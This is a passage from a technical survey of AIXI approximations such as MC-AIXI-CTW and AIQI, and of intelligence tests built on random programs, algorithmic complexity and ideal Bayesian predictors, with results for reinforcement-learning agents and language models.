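| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
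| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock and then play paper, which yields one certain win every four rounds on average. In the grid, an agent that can't see where it is has to find a corner, and is then placed in a random cell. Alternating between right and down takes a total of 62 moves from the 15 starting cells, so the best average is 15/62 arrivals per move.

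In Tiger, opening one door earns a reward of 10 for finding gold, and opening the other brings a penalty of 100 for finding a tiger. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. The best policy is to listen until the answers have favored one door two more times than the other. The agent's average score of 1.12 over 5,000 cycles is above the optimum only by luck, since opening the tiger's door one or two fewer times noticeably raises the average.

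Kuhn poker has three cards, and the opponent plays a strategy that limits the agent to winning an average of 1/18 of a chip per round. The agent needed five million rounds to learn this game, although it had to simulate only 250 futures before each action.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only the first action of each simulated future. The scores barely changed in most games, but fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in an extended version of Tiger, in which the agent must sit down to listen and stand up to open a door. For most of these games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

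MC-AIXI-CTW matched or outperformed two other learning algorithms on all eight small games. U-Tree, which splits histories into groups when they lead to statistically different rewards, did well in most games but was too slow for long runs. Active-LZ, based on a file-compression method, learned much more slowly and couldn't handle tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time. Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed, though they tuned it separately for each game.

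The Pac-Man test suggests that the approximation loses much of AIXI's generality, although *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the short version of the work, says that this generality "can be largely preserved". Each cycle takes up 26 bits of history, so a model with a depth of 96 bits can use fewer than four cycles. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

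Its guarantees are limited in the same way. If the trees can express the true environment, the average squared error in the agent's estimates of a policy's value shrinks towards zero. Its average reward should also approach the optimum if the environment depends on a limited number of recent cycles and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the reward claim isn't completely rigorous.

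### What followed MC-AIXI-CTW

Later work mostly enlarged the set of hypotheses. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) let their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, describe its history with logical formulas instead of raw recent bits. The agent selects a useful set of these formulas and applies context tree weighting to the resulting description. They tested it on controlling epidemics in large contact networks.

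Φ-AIXI-CTW fixes its features at the start. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) removes this restriction by letting a person or another program supply new models while the agent is running. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a modified version, Dynamic Hedge AIXI, which uses a standard method called Hedge to shift weight towards the models that have performed best. Hedge's regret bound compares the agent only with the supplied models. AIXI's prior contains every computable model from the beginning, but these agents depend on outside sources for new models, as scientists do in Putnam's account.

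Noah (2026), in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, reports that a new implementation of the original agent runs 70 to 140 times as fast as a widely available Python version and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as one in C++. With equal experience, there was no clear difference in reward. In 18 trials, the new version earned more than both of the others in five and less than both in six.

### AIQI: predicting reward directly

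MC-AIXI-CTW spends most of its time simulating futures. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, avoids this by predicting its own *return* after each available action instead of modelling the environment. The return is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, rounded down to one of M levels. AIQI predicts it using a weighted mixture of hypotheses about returns.

A return isn't known until H cycles later, so the most recent examples are always incomplete. AIQI therefore uses N predictors that take turns, where N is at least H. Each learns only from the returns at its own turns, which come N cycles apart, so its last return is complete by the time it predicts again.

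Kim and Lee give settings sufficient to keep AIQI within any chosen ε of the best possible value in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, these settings are returns over 149 cycles, 2,000 levels, 226 predictors and one random action in 2,000. The theorem doesn't specify how long AIQI takes to get within ε.

The proof's "grain of truth" assumption is hard to satisfy, because AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of the returns that result from acting on those same hypotheses. Kim and Lee point to a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can make the hypotheses and the actions consistent. Their method also gives a guarantee for a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its environment.

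Lacking a model of the environment is a disadvantage when an agent learns by watching another agent. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for pressing the green button four times in a row, nothing for starting with green and then pressing anything else, and 0.2 for starting with any other button. A careless demonstrator who starts with green completes the sequence only one time in ten. AIQI learns that starting with green yields 0.1 on average, so it avoids doing so. An agent that models the environment can infer that four green presses yield 1, even if it has rarely seen the sequence completed. Kim and Lee use a task like this to prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another agent's history where AIXI would succeed.

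AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict returns, has been compared with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each, AIQI-CTW earned more for a given amount of computing time in all three games. This is good evidence that skipping MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations saves time. Noah's implementation of AIQI-CTW also runs 5 to 10 times as fast as MC-AIXI-CTW in the same library.

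Kim and Lee's experiments aren't evidence that AIQI-CTW ends up with a better policy than MC-AIXI-CTW. To keep the running time manageable, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles and AIQI-CTW after 100,000. For the same reason, they allowed MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per action in the grid, compared with 500 in the original experiments. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

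The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for the experiments. In rock-paper-scissors, AIQI-CTW computed returns over four cycles and used nine levels and four predictors. All three games used N equal to H, which satisfies the theorem's conditions only if ε is at least 5. The guarantee is then empty, because no agent can fall short by more than 1.

### A mixture of every computable measure

The agents that people have run all use a reduced set of hypotheses. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (Wyeth, Ebtekar and Hutter, August 2026) presents a way to keep every computable hypothesis and still produce estimates that converge. The paper is about prediction, but the same mixture could serve as a prior for AIXI.

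A *measure* is a rule whose probabilities always add up properly, unlike the leaky semimeasures in Solomonoff's mixture. No program can list exactly the machines that compute measures, so Wyeth repairs the ones that stall or contradict themselves:

1. Ask a machine for the probabilities of longer and longer sequences, to greater and greater precision, with a limit on the time for each answer.
2. Stop at the first answer that is late or inconsistent. A machine that gives both 0 and 1 a probability of 0.7 fails at once.
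3. Keep the answers received so far and fill in the rest by a fixed rule that produces a proper measure.
4. Repeat with a higher time limit.

If the machine computes a measure, the estimates converge to that measure. If it doesn't, it fails at some point, and the estimates converge to a computable measure made up of its answers before that point and the filled-in remainder. Averaging over all machines with suitable weights gives a mixture that dominates every computable measure and loses no probability.

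The algorithm is *anytime*, meaning one can stop it at any point and use the current estimate. But a machine that looks faulty may only be slow, so the estimate can still rise or fall. Wyeth's mixture therefore does not allow the one-sided check on the ideal's loss that Solomonoff's mixture does. It also does worse than Solomonoff's on some infinite sequences, and its next-symbol forecasts are no easier to compute.

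### Measuring the distance to the ideal

A proof of convergence shows only what an agent converges to. AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow. With more data and more simulations, MC-AIXI-CTW approaches the best policy for environments that its trees can describe. Its trees can't describe the digits of π, so it will never learn to predict them. Like the other long-run guarantees, convergence implies nothing about performance at a given time.

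In the four games in the table, we can compare MC-AIXI-CTW directly with the optimum. By the end of training it matched the optimum to within sampling error, so even AIXI could not have done noticeably better from then on. But the optimal scores are those of a player who already knows the game. AIXI would have to learn it too, and nobody can calculate how many rounds of Kuhn poker that would take. We therefore don't know how many of the five million rounds were needed only because MC-AIXI-CTW is an approximation.

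The agent improved at Pac-Man with both experience and search, as Genewein and colleagues expect of approximations to AIXI. But nobody knows the optimal score, so the improvement doesn't show whether the agent was close to optimal play or still far from it.

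## Tests built on random programs

The Legg–Hutter score is a weighted sum over infinitely many environments. This sum is a kind of average, so it can be estimated from a sample. Random bits produce each program with a probability equal to its weight in the universal prior. A tester can therefore draw random programs on a chosen machine, run the agent in each one and take the unweighted average of its rewards, without knowing the complexity of any environment.

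The sample also gives an error bar. Suppose rewards run from −100 to 100 and vary between programs with a standard deviation of 60. With 10,000 programs, the standard error is 60/√10,000 = 0.6, so the estimate is within about 1.2 points of the true average 95% of the time. Halving that error takes four times as many programs.

### Environments in BF

Legg and Veness used this method in 2011 to build the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test, or AIQ. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, which they chose because random sequences of its symbols make valid programs. The symbols move a pointer left or right along a tape, increase or decrease the cell under it by one, read input, write output, and open or close a loop.

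In each cycle, the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random value, so environments can be noisy. Because of the reward-reversing bit at the front of each program, an agent that acts at random scores zero.

Some programs never finish a cycle, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also end the cycle when a program tries to write more than its reward and observation, which helps about 90% of programs finish within the limit. They discard programs that never read or never write as well.

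They mostly avoided discounting because it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. Instead, each trial lasts a fixed number of cycles that all count equally. Testing one agent with one group of settings on 10,000 programs, for 100,000 cycles each, takes a billion cycles, so they looked for ways to get the same accuracy from fewer runs.

The most effective statistical technique was to group programs by length and by the patterns of symbols in them, then draw more from the groups where the agent's reward varies most. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 10 in a group containing four fifths of programs and 60 in a group containing the rest, and the average reward is the same in both. Ordinary sampling draws four programs from the first group for every one from the second. The best split is proportional to each group's share times its standard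 deviation, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the first and 0.2 × 60 = 12 for the second, or two programs to three. The tester then weights each group's average reward by the group's share of all programs. This gives the same accuracy as ordinary sampling with half as many runs. In the AIQ test, the technique reduced the number of runs needed by about a factor of four.

Two agents can also take the test on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier set. Running every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, helped less, typically by a factor below 1.5.

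### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random ignores everything and acts at random.
- Freq keeps the average reward of each action, ignores its observations, and usually picks the best action so far.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
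- HLQ(λ) does the same and adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is the approximation of AIXI that learns with context trees and plans by simulating futures.

In episodes of 100,000 cycles, with five possible symbols per cell, the scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness expected. In shorter episodes every learning agent scored lower, and the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI dropped because it learned too slowly. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do well in short runs but failed. So whether the most AIXI-like agent comes first depends on the episode length the tester chooses.

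MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it simulated more futures before each action. Giving its model a longer history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, though the error bars were too wide to be sure. A larger model might have scored better with longer episodes.

The earlier finding that small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference comes from a series of checks by Legg and Veness. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of five, lengthened the observations, reversed the order of the reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. Larger sets of actions and observations slowed all the agents down.

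### Vadinský's reproduction

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, reran the test. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents agreed well with the originals, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of possible observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report.

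Vadinský considers the test reliable overall but lists several faults. The results depend on the reference machine and the settings. The differences between agents are small, which suggests the environments may not be complex enough to separate them. Testing an agent with adjustable parameters also takes longer, because its score isn't very informative until a long search has found good values for them.

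The disagreement over MC-AIXI is the most awkward of these results, because MC-AIXI was supposed to show that agents closer to AIXI score higher on the test. Even so, Vadinský's *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018) concludes that AIQ was the most suitable practical test then available. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2023) later reported that two agents that learn with neural networks reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning when they had enough training. Either these agents are no better than Q-learning at this kind of task, or the highest score achievable on the test is too low to show a difference.

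### Which score AIQ estimates

AIQ's error bars cover only sampling error, not the uncertainty from the programs that Legg and Veness discarded. Suppose an agent averages 60 on the 90% of programs that finish in time, and the other 10% would finish if given longer. Its average over all the programs could be anywhere from 44 to 64, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow that range.

The time limit also removes environments that are simple but slow, such as the short program that plays perfect chess, even though the Legg–Hutter score counts them. AIQ therefore measures average reward over fast programs in one small language. The test isn't trivial, since more than 60% of the programs had over ten symbols, and Legg and Veness found many environments of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. But the error bar applies only to this average, and no theorem connects the average to the score on another machine.

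In theory, the cuts let a program compute the highest possible AIQ to any accuracy, because steps are limited, episodes have a fixed length and the set of symbols is finite. In practice, the tree of possible futures over 100,000 cycles is far too large to search, as is the full game tree of chess, so an agent's AIQ still can't be expressed as a fraction of the best possible one.

### A test that adapts to its subject

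Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object to drawing environments from the universal prior. They estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments, with complexities of up to four bits, would have about 95% of the weight. That figure depends on the machine, and the AIQ programs were much less concentrated, partly because the filters remove many of the shortest ones. Their stronger objection is that many simple environments can't distinguish one agent from another, because nothing the agent does affects its reward.

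Complex environments can be just as uninformative. For example, one might behave very simply unless the agent begins with a particular sequence of 20 actions. With two actions to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of ever seeing the complicated part.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only environments in which the agent can always still influence its reward, and in which random actions earn zero on average. They measure complexity as program length plus the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond, which is computable if one limits the number of cycles. Their "anytime" test then adjusts itself to the subject:

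1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment of about the current complexity, let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Change the complexity in proportion to half the reward. At a complexity of 10, a reward of 0.4 raises it to 12 and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8.
4. Lengthen the time limit by half and go back to step 2.

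The tester can stop at any point, and the score is the average of the recorded rewards. An agent that fails on purpose to get back to easier environments receives negative rewards for failing.

The timing rule penalizes slow subjects. A 20-minute test covers about 50 environments, and someone who needs four seconds per action would run out of time in each of the first 38 before acting. Those environments count as zeros, so even a perfect reward in the other 12 would give a score of only 0.24. Doubling the length of the test adds fewer than two environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters in a short test, and they allow a longer initial time limit if the tester knows something about the subject. But if a person and a program start from different limits, their tests are not quite the same.

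### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version, without the timing rule, to Q-learning and to 20 students and staff from a university department. Each environment is a set of three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil move around it in a fixed, repeating pattern and leave rewards and penalties in the cells they visit. The subject sees all the cells but has to work out which character is which and where they will go next. A test has seven environments and 350 moves. People saw neutral symbols instead of the names, and coloured arrows showed them the rewards.

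People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Based on the reported statistics, the true gap could range from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for people. Twenty volunteers are too few to show that the two are equal, but enough to make a large human advantage on this test unlikely.

Several design choices favoured Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had picked its two main parameters from 400 combinations by running it on random environments of the same general kind. The patterns didn't react to anything the subject did, and little that people learned in one environment was useful in the next. Legg and Veness suspected that randomly generated patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people.

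Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded from the unexpected tie that their test probably wasn't general enough, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They added that a test which works among people or among machines may fail to measure both on one scale. This is sensible, but it shows that researchers validate such tests against informal opinions about who is more intelligent. They treated the tie as evidence against this test, just as they had treated the expected order of agents as evidence for AIQ.

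If the formal definition were the authority instead, the tie would be a finding about people. Human intelligence relies heavily on knowledge of a particular world, and a test that removes this knowledge to be fair to machines also removes much of what makes people capable.

### Writing the shortest program

Tests of language models in this tradition have mostly gone back to fixed sequences, where the model's actions don't affect what it sees next. Legg and Veness had criticised an early sequence test, the 1998 C-test, for leaving out exploration. Fixed-sequence tests are therefore closer to Solomonoff induction than to AIXI, and can't estimate a Legg–Hutter score.

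In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a sequence of bytes and must write the shortest program that prints it. One example is 74 bytes (592 bits) long and consists of an arbitrary list of numbers, three runs that rise in equal steps, and a repeat of part of the list. The standard compression program gzip fails to shorten it. A program that prints it, written in a small language designed for the purpose, takes 320 bits, of which 181 store the arbitrary list.

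The test uses a megabyte each of text, DNA and several audio formats, cut into 128-byte pieces, plus artificial sequences made by random programs. A program counts as correct only if it reproduces the sequence exactly. Yoran and colleagues then divide the program's compressed length by the length of the sequence compressed with gzip. A ratio below 1 means the compressed program is shorter than the gzipped sequence.

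| Model | Correct on artificial sequences | Length relative to gzip | Correct on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.3% | 2.18 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.65 | 54.2% |
| SeqCoder 8B, trained for the task | 92.5% | 0.56 | 0% |

The lengths are for correct programs on the artificial sequences. In a sample of correct answers on natural data, over 95% of the programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B just repeated the input in some form, so GPT-4o's better results on text than on sequences with clear patterns are misleading. SeqCoder, trained on a million artificial examples, beat gzip on other artificial sequences but failed almost completely on natural data.

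These models date from 2024, and models have since improved so much at programming that the scores don't show whether the test is hard now.

Yoran and colleagues argue that the test can't saturate, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and someone might always find a shorter program. But the test could still stop being informative. If the best program for a snippet of audio is hardly shorter than the snippet, a good model will soon run out of improvements, and nobody will be able to prove that it has. The lengths also depend on the programming language and on how one encodes a program. For example, Python's standard library doesn't count toward a program's length here, and Yoran and colleagues attribute the long programs in the table partly to gzip's poor fit with Python.

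### SuperARC and C-test ONE

SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, also requires models to give the pattern behind sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), its central finding is that models mostly respond with the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence. He isn't a neutral judge, because he co-invented the original C-test and designed a rival to SuperARC.

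He objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't check whether each has only one reasonable continuation. For example, the letters a, b, b, c, c continue with c if the nth letter appears n times, but with d if every letter after a appears twice. This objection matters more when a model has to predict what comes next than when it only has to reproduce the sequence with a short program, since one can run the program to check its output.

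The deeper dispute is over whether a test should draw on shared cultural knowledge. By Hernández-Orallo's account, SuperARC treats this knowledge as contamination and uses binary strings to avoid it. His own test, C-test ONE, published in October 2026, draws on it by using a language model as the reference machine. The phrase "the kings and queens of England" then counts as a short program for the list of monarchs, because the model can already produce the list from that phrase.

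A typical item shows the first letters of the chemical symbols, H, H, L, B, B, C and so on, and asks for the next five terms. Its difficulty in bits is

cost of the cheapest hint + log₂(number of tokens the reference model generates)

where the hint must lead the reference model to the right continuation. The cost of a hint is the reference model's log loss on its words after seeing the start of the sequence. A hint that costs 20 bits and leads to 1,024 tokens of reasoning gives a difficulty of 30 bits. The formula is a version of a measure by Leonid Levin, and it approximates the logarithm of the time that a systematic search for the answer would take. Each extra bit doubles the search.

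Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 candidate sequences, of which 51 passed checks for consistent answers, rival continuations, and hints that worked on the reference model, Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo gave these to twelve language models. Difficulty predicted failure well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 with correct answers. The part of the difficulty score that came from the hint had a correlation of −0.78 on its own, so the running time, which makes the measure computable in theory, added almost nothing here. Ten of the models also had a score on Epoch AI's general capability index, and their ranking on this test had a correlation of 0.76 with their ranking on the index.

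The table gives the difficulties, in bits, at which each model's fitted success rate falls to two thirds and then to one third. The two Claude models marked with a star refused so many items that Hernández-Orallo tested versions with a fallback.

| Model | Reference: Qwen3-14B | Reference: Phi-4 | Reference: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129–190 | 125–178 | 194–283 |
| Claude Opus 5* | 119–182 | 128–177 | 176–266 |
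| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116–171 | 122–162 | 166–244 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | 116–165 | 130–174 | 167–238 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69–105 | 59–97 | 88–153 |

The hardest item had a difficulty of 380 bits on Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits a "supra-intelligence window", where a small model can certify questions that the best model tested usually fails. However, the window contains few items, and each difficulty is only an upper bound. The search may have missed a hint that takes fewer bits, so an item rated at 380 bits may be much easier. The answer key could also contain errors, because it consists of answers that Gemini 3.6 Flash gave consistently on repeated runs. The reference model has to reach the same answer with a hint, which gives some protection against errors but doesn't prove that the answer is right.

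The three columns are also a rare measurement of how much the reference machine matters for frontier systems. On Qwen3-14B, the midpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol's range is 9 bits above that of Claude Opus 5. On Phi-4, the midpoints for these two models and Claude Fable 5.1 are within one bit of each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is the lowest. The figures for Qwen3-8B are less reliable, because its hardest certified item had a difficulty of only 190 bits and most of the column is extrapolated. Larger differences between models are more consistent across machines. GPT-5.6 Sol's midpoint is between 1.8 and 2 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three, although each model's number of bits changes a great deal.

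## Comparing neural networks with ideal predictors

Researchers who generate their own test data can sometimes compute the best possible forecasts for it. They can then measure exactly how far a neural network's forecasts are from the ideal, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

### Language models against 86 million programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, made this comparison for language models. The five instructions of their reference machine, F, move left or right along a tape of bits, flip the current bit, and open or close a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, for at most 1,024 steps each, and gave shorter programs more weight. To make a forecast, they discarded the programs that contradicted the examples so far and added up the weights of the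 rest. This is a version of Solomonoff induction limited to programs that are short and fast enough to run.

Ozelim and Zenil used two kinds of task. One shows a model some inputs to a hidden program with the resulting outputs, then asks for the output on a new input. The other reveals an output one symbol at a time and asks for the probabilities that a 0, a 1 or the end comes next. They tested 105 combinations of model and settings, and could read the probabilities in 81 of them, which covered 46 models.

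On the first kind of question, the models' average accuracy after eight examples was 62%, and the best was 92%. The ideal predictor reached 98% after four examples and 100% after five.

The models' probabilities were much worse than their answers. Across the two kinds of task, 45 of the 46 models gave probabilities further from the ideal than a rule that always gives a third each to 0, 1 and the end. In the second kind, the models' average distance from the ideal was between 0.29 and 0.50 bits at every position, compared with 0.19 bits for the one-third rule. GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% of the answers right, but its probabilities were further from the ideal than the median model's.

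These bits measure Jensen–Shannon divergence, not regret. The divergence between two sets of probabilities is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the ideal predictor is certain of a symbol and a model gives it a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.31 bits and the regret is 1 bit. If the model instead gives the symbol one chance in a million, the divergence rises only to about 1 bit, while the regret rises to about 20.

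The end symbol accounts for 89% of the divergence in the second kind of task. The median model gave a 44% probability to the output ending before its first symbol, which is impossible. Ozelim and Zenil suggest that this may be a side effect of how chat models end their messages, but they didn't test the idea. When they looked only at the 0s and 1s, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the ideal than an even split.

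Of the models' wrong answers, 41% were copies of an output in the examples, and the share rose to 70% after eight examples. Models also began to fail tasks they had already solved as they saw more examples, about one for every two tasks that an extra example helped them solve. The ideal predictor did this once for every nine tasks it solved, and always recovered.

The distances are hard to interpret because the prompt doesn't describe F or the weights, although it does specify that one fixed program produced the examples. A model with a sensible prior over some other kind of program would therefore also be some distance from the ideal. Ozelim and Zenil say that a test whose prompt describes F is still needed.

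They also selected the tasks, for example by using only outputs of three to eight bits, so their predictor isn't quite ideal for the test tasks. When the predictor gave at least a 50% probability that the output would end, it ended 20% of the time. The models' average forecast in those cases was 24%, which was much closer.

### Training networks on random programs

A network that had been trained on F's outputs could have learned F's prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, had already tried something similar with a universal machine:

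1. Write a random program.
2. Run it, with limits on the program's length, its running time and the length of its output.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss on the output.
4. Repeat with a new program.

The network is not given the programs, and its parameters are fixed after training, so it has to infer the pattern in each new sequence from the symbols so far. The mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often each came up in training, has the lowest expected loss. As the limits rise, this mixture approaches the normalised version of Solomonoff's prior. A network would too if it could represent the mixture and training could find the right parameters, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call those assumptions unrealistic.

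Most random programs do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting programs 137 times as common by choosing instructions with unequal probabilities. Sampling programs this way, like sampling them with a biased coin, still gives a universal prior under mild conditions, but for a different universal machine.

Context tree weighting is the optimal predictor for data generated by random trees like those it uses, so the gap to the ideal could be measured exactly for this one kind of data. On 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformers (the design behind today's language models) matched it, as did the largest LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs still predicted well but the Transformers had difficulty.

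The architecture behind most language models can therefore reach the optimum when trained on the right source. This suggests that the large distances in Ozelim and Zenil's test are at least partly due to what the models had learned in training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact optimum for data from random programs. Ozelim and Zenil point out that the networks could therefore be compared only with a loose upper bound on the lowest possible loss. Larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on random programs transferred some of their skill to other tasks. These results are good evidence that random programs are useful training data, but they don't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction.

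### Nearly ideal on average

Even a network trained on the right data will have a loss slightly above the lowest possible value. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out how much a small excess matters.

Let η be the network's expected total log loss minus the ideal predictor's, on sequences drawn from the ideal predictor's own mixture. For a source with weight w in the mixture, the ideal predictor's regret bound is log₂(1/w) bits, and the bound on the network's expected regret is

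1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For a source with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and an η of 0.01 bits, the ideal predictor's bound is 20 bits and the network's is about 16,600.

Li and Teng show that a better proof can't remove the term η/w, by constructing a predictor that does almost as badly as the bound allows:

1. Choose an endless sequence whose opening symbols have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture.
2. Copy the ideal predictor's forecasts everywhere except after this opening. There, guess 50% for each of the next 10,485 symbols of the sequence.
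3. The opening comes up about once in a million sequences, so the guesses add less than 0.01 bits to the expected loss.
4. On the chosen sequence, the guesses cost 10,485 bits.

If we average over sources according to their weights, the extra error is only of the order of η. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and very badly in an environment that was rare in its training data. If no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training, Li and Teng's bound on the error grows roughly in proportion to C. They see this as a reason to add synthetic data for important tasks that are rare in the training set.

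The bad predictor was built by hand, and the theorem doesn't imply that training would produce one like it, but an average log loss can't rule that out.

### The claim that language models approximate the ideal

Language models train mostly on text, not on the output of random programs. Some researchers still argue that these models approximate Solomonoff induction, because prediction and compression are closely connected.

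*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes how predictors can be turned into compressors and compressors into predictors. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor whose files are about as long as the predictor's log loss. Conversely, any compressor can make predictions. If adding a symbol to a file lengthens the compressed version by three bits, the implied probability of that symbol is one eighth.

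Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, go further. They claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior M, and that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) approximates Solomonoff induction. In outline, their argument is:

1. With arithmetic coding, a language model can compress a text x to about as many bits as its log loss on x.
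2. The model, a decoder and the compressed text together form a program that prints x.
3. M(x) is a sum over all programs that print x, so it includes this one. The lower the model's loss, the shorter the program and the more it adds to M(x).
4. If programs of this kind account for nearly all of M(x), the model's forecast of the next token is close to the ideal predictor's.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the construction but point out that the last step rests on an assumption, which Wan and Mei state explicitly in a later version. For example, suppose M(x) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the programs built from the model contribute 2⁻²⁰⁰. If training lowers the model's loss on x by 50 bits, their contribution rises by a factor of 2⁵⁰, to 2⁻¹⁵⁰. They still account for less than a trillionth of M(x),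 so the ideal forecast depends almost entirely on other programs.

For short texts, the assumption is almost certainly false on an ordinary reference machine. A program that contains a language model must include its parameters, which take up billions of bits, while a program that simply stores a page of text needs only a few thousand. The assumption is more plausible if the background information, or *information vantage point*, already includes the model, but then the model is close to the ideal largely because someone built it into the ideal.

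The first three steps also apply to any computable predictor. For example, Laplace's rule and a decoder form a program that prints x, and a lower loss makes that program shorter too. Language models would differ from other predictors in the size of their contribution, but the argument doesn't establish that difference. Sterkenburg is more generally sceptical about what the ideal predictor contributes to machine learning.

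Wan and Mei conclude from the theory that a prompt's worked examples should be the ones about which the model is least confident. In their experiments, choosing examples this way improved accuracy on text classification, especially for smaller models. The recommendation could have failed this test, but its success is weak evidence for the theory, because the idea that learners gain most from examples they find difficult is much older and doesn't require a universal prior.

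A more direct test is to give language models a task designed for Solomonoff induction. *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that larger models didn't consistently do better, apart from a slight advantage on long sequences. The author suggests that larger models may take longer to identify what the task requires, but leaves open whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that works reasonably well.

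### An ideal that can be trained

Young and Witbrock have also proposed modelling Transformers as limited approximations to Solomonoff induction. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) says that this work, like Wan and Mei's, misses an important part of how language models operate. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, but a language model first trains on many separate documents and then predicts new ones.

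Joining all the documents into one long sequence would add information that isn't in any of them. If they were in alphabetical order, for example, the ideal predictor would learn the order and use it to predict the next document.

Young's alternative starts with a weighted mixture of universal machines, each with its own universal prior:

1. For each training document, multiply every machine's weight by the probability that its prior gives the document.
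2. After training, rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Predict a new document with the reweighted mixture of priors.

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the documents doesn't matter. Young proves that the complexity of whatever produced the documents limits the total excess loss over a data set, so the average excess per document shrinks to zero as the data set grows. On a single sequence, the method is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some universal machine.

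An ideal predictor that has already seen data seems a fairer ideal for a trained language model than one that has seen none. But it is no easier to compute, so it doesn't help us measure how far a particular model falls short.

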